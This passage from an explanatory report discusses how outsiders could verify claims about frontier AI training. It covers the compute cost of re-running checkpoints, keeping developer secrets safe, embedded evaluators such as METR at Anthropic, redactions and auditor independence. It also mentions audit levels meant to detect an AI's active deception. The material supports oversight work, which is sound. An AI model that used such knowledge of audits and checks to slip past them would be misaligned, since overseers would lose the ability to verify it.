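Training takes up most of the budget. Suppose the reinforcement-learning stage has 5,000 updates, with a committed checkpoint every 100. Re-running five random stretches between checkpoints and two suspicious ones takes 700 updates, and six branches of 50 updates take another 300. Together, they use about 20% as much compute as the stage itself. With only two random stretches, the two suspicious ones and no branches, the figure would be 8%. Cankaya expects political and commercial acceptance of his own system to depend on keeping the cost of verification below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%.

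A complete reference run by the verifier would take far more compute than using earlier checkpoints and short branches. SciCheck needs a complete run, which is the main reason its verification takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as retraining the network once. That is practical for a network with 500,000 weights but not for a frontier model, so a verifier would normally have to rely on the checkpoints and branches.

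The checks don't necessarily delay a release. Apollo points out that evaluators can examine intermediate checkpoints during training, whereas they can't start evaluating the final model until it is nearly finished. The final checkpoint still needs its own inspection, but by then the verifier will have tested its tools on the earlier ones.

Apollo distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from secrets that fit into a few sentences, such as the design of an algorithm. To protect bulk secrets, the verifier can work on the developer's machines under a limit on how much data leaves them. The limit doesn't protect a short secret, because the verifier can remember it, so the usual protection is a confidentiality agreement.

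Most of the joint procedure does not require exporting bulk data. A probe produces a few numbers per checkpoint, and a protected environment can keep both the probe and the weights secret. The verifier could search the training data by sending the developer instructions for a language model that scores each example, and receive only the scores and a few of the highest-scoring examples. Reading the grader code is harder to arrange because even a few lines could reveal how the developer designs its rewards.

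Developers also have to worry about the verifier's security. METR says attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its public systems, although it believes they reached no sensitive information.

### Access for outside auditors

Apollo's proposal would give outsiders many of the materials they need to verify training. They could test intermediate checkpoints, examine the training data and rewards, and review a log of the developer's decisions. The checkpoint tests would cover only behaviour and chains of thought, so a verifier would still need access to activations. Verification would also require commitments and re-runs. Apollo thinks developers could start now by running an outsider's tests on their own checkpoints, and later give outsiders access to old training runs, because the secrets in those runs have lost some of their value.

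*Frontier AI Auditing* calls for access to model internals, training processes, records of computing use, and staff. But the two highest of its four levels of assurance, including the one meant to detect active deception, are not yet feasible. The paper also recommends that audit findings expire when the conditions behind them change. For a training claim, an obvious reason for findings to expire would be a change in the hash of the deployed weights.

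In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that six people from METR have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question. Other evaluators get less access, and those at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels need approval to publish.

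*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, an article on the French news site Clubic, reports that Anthropic wants evaluators' access to extend to training and safeguards. That could include both training records and inspection of the weights. However, METR can't normally see the model's architecture, which a verifier needs to repeat a training step or to know which layer a probe reads. Anthropic says it will generally try to share the architecture, after an internal review, when an assessment depends on it. Otherwise, Anthropic's own staff might have to run these checks under METR's supervision, which would again make verification partly dependent on the developer.

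Redactions limit how much the public can learn from such access. Anthropic provided sensitive internal data and staff interviews for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), under an arrangement that predates the embedded team. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledges that this makes METR's work harder to check. He defends the redactions by saying the details could help other companies speed up.

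An earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), shows the opposite combination. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and couldn't examine the underlying evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing, so readers could see all of the reviewers' reasoning.

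An auditor could probably publish the wording of a claim about training, the number of checkpoints and stretches of training it tested, the pass criteria, and the number of failed checks without revealing secrets. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of verification and auditing may be premature, because companies rarely make claims precise enough to confirm or refute. A claim with an annex of declared uses would at least avoid that problem.

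The auditor's independence is a separate concern. OpenAI has also committed to embedded evaluators, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that all of this is voluntary and that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders can investigate. Anthropic will pay Accenture, which it named as its first embedded evaluator, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody in this role should have other significant business with the company they assess. *Frontier AI Auditing* would require auditors to disclose their financial ties and people who move between auditing and the industry to observe a waiting period.
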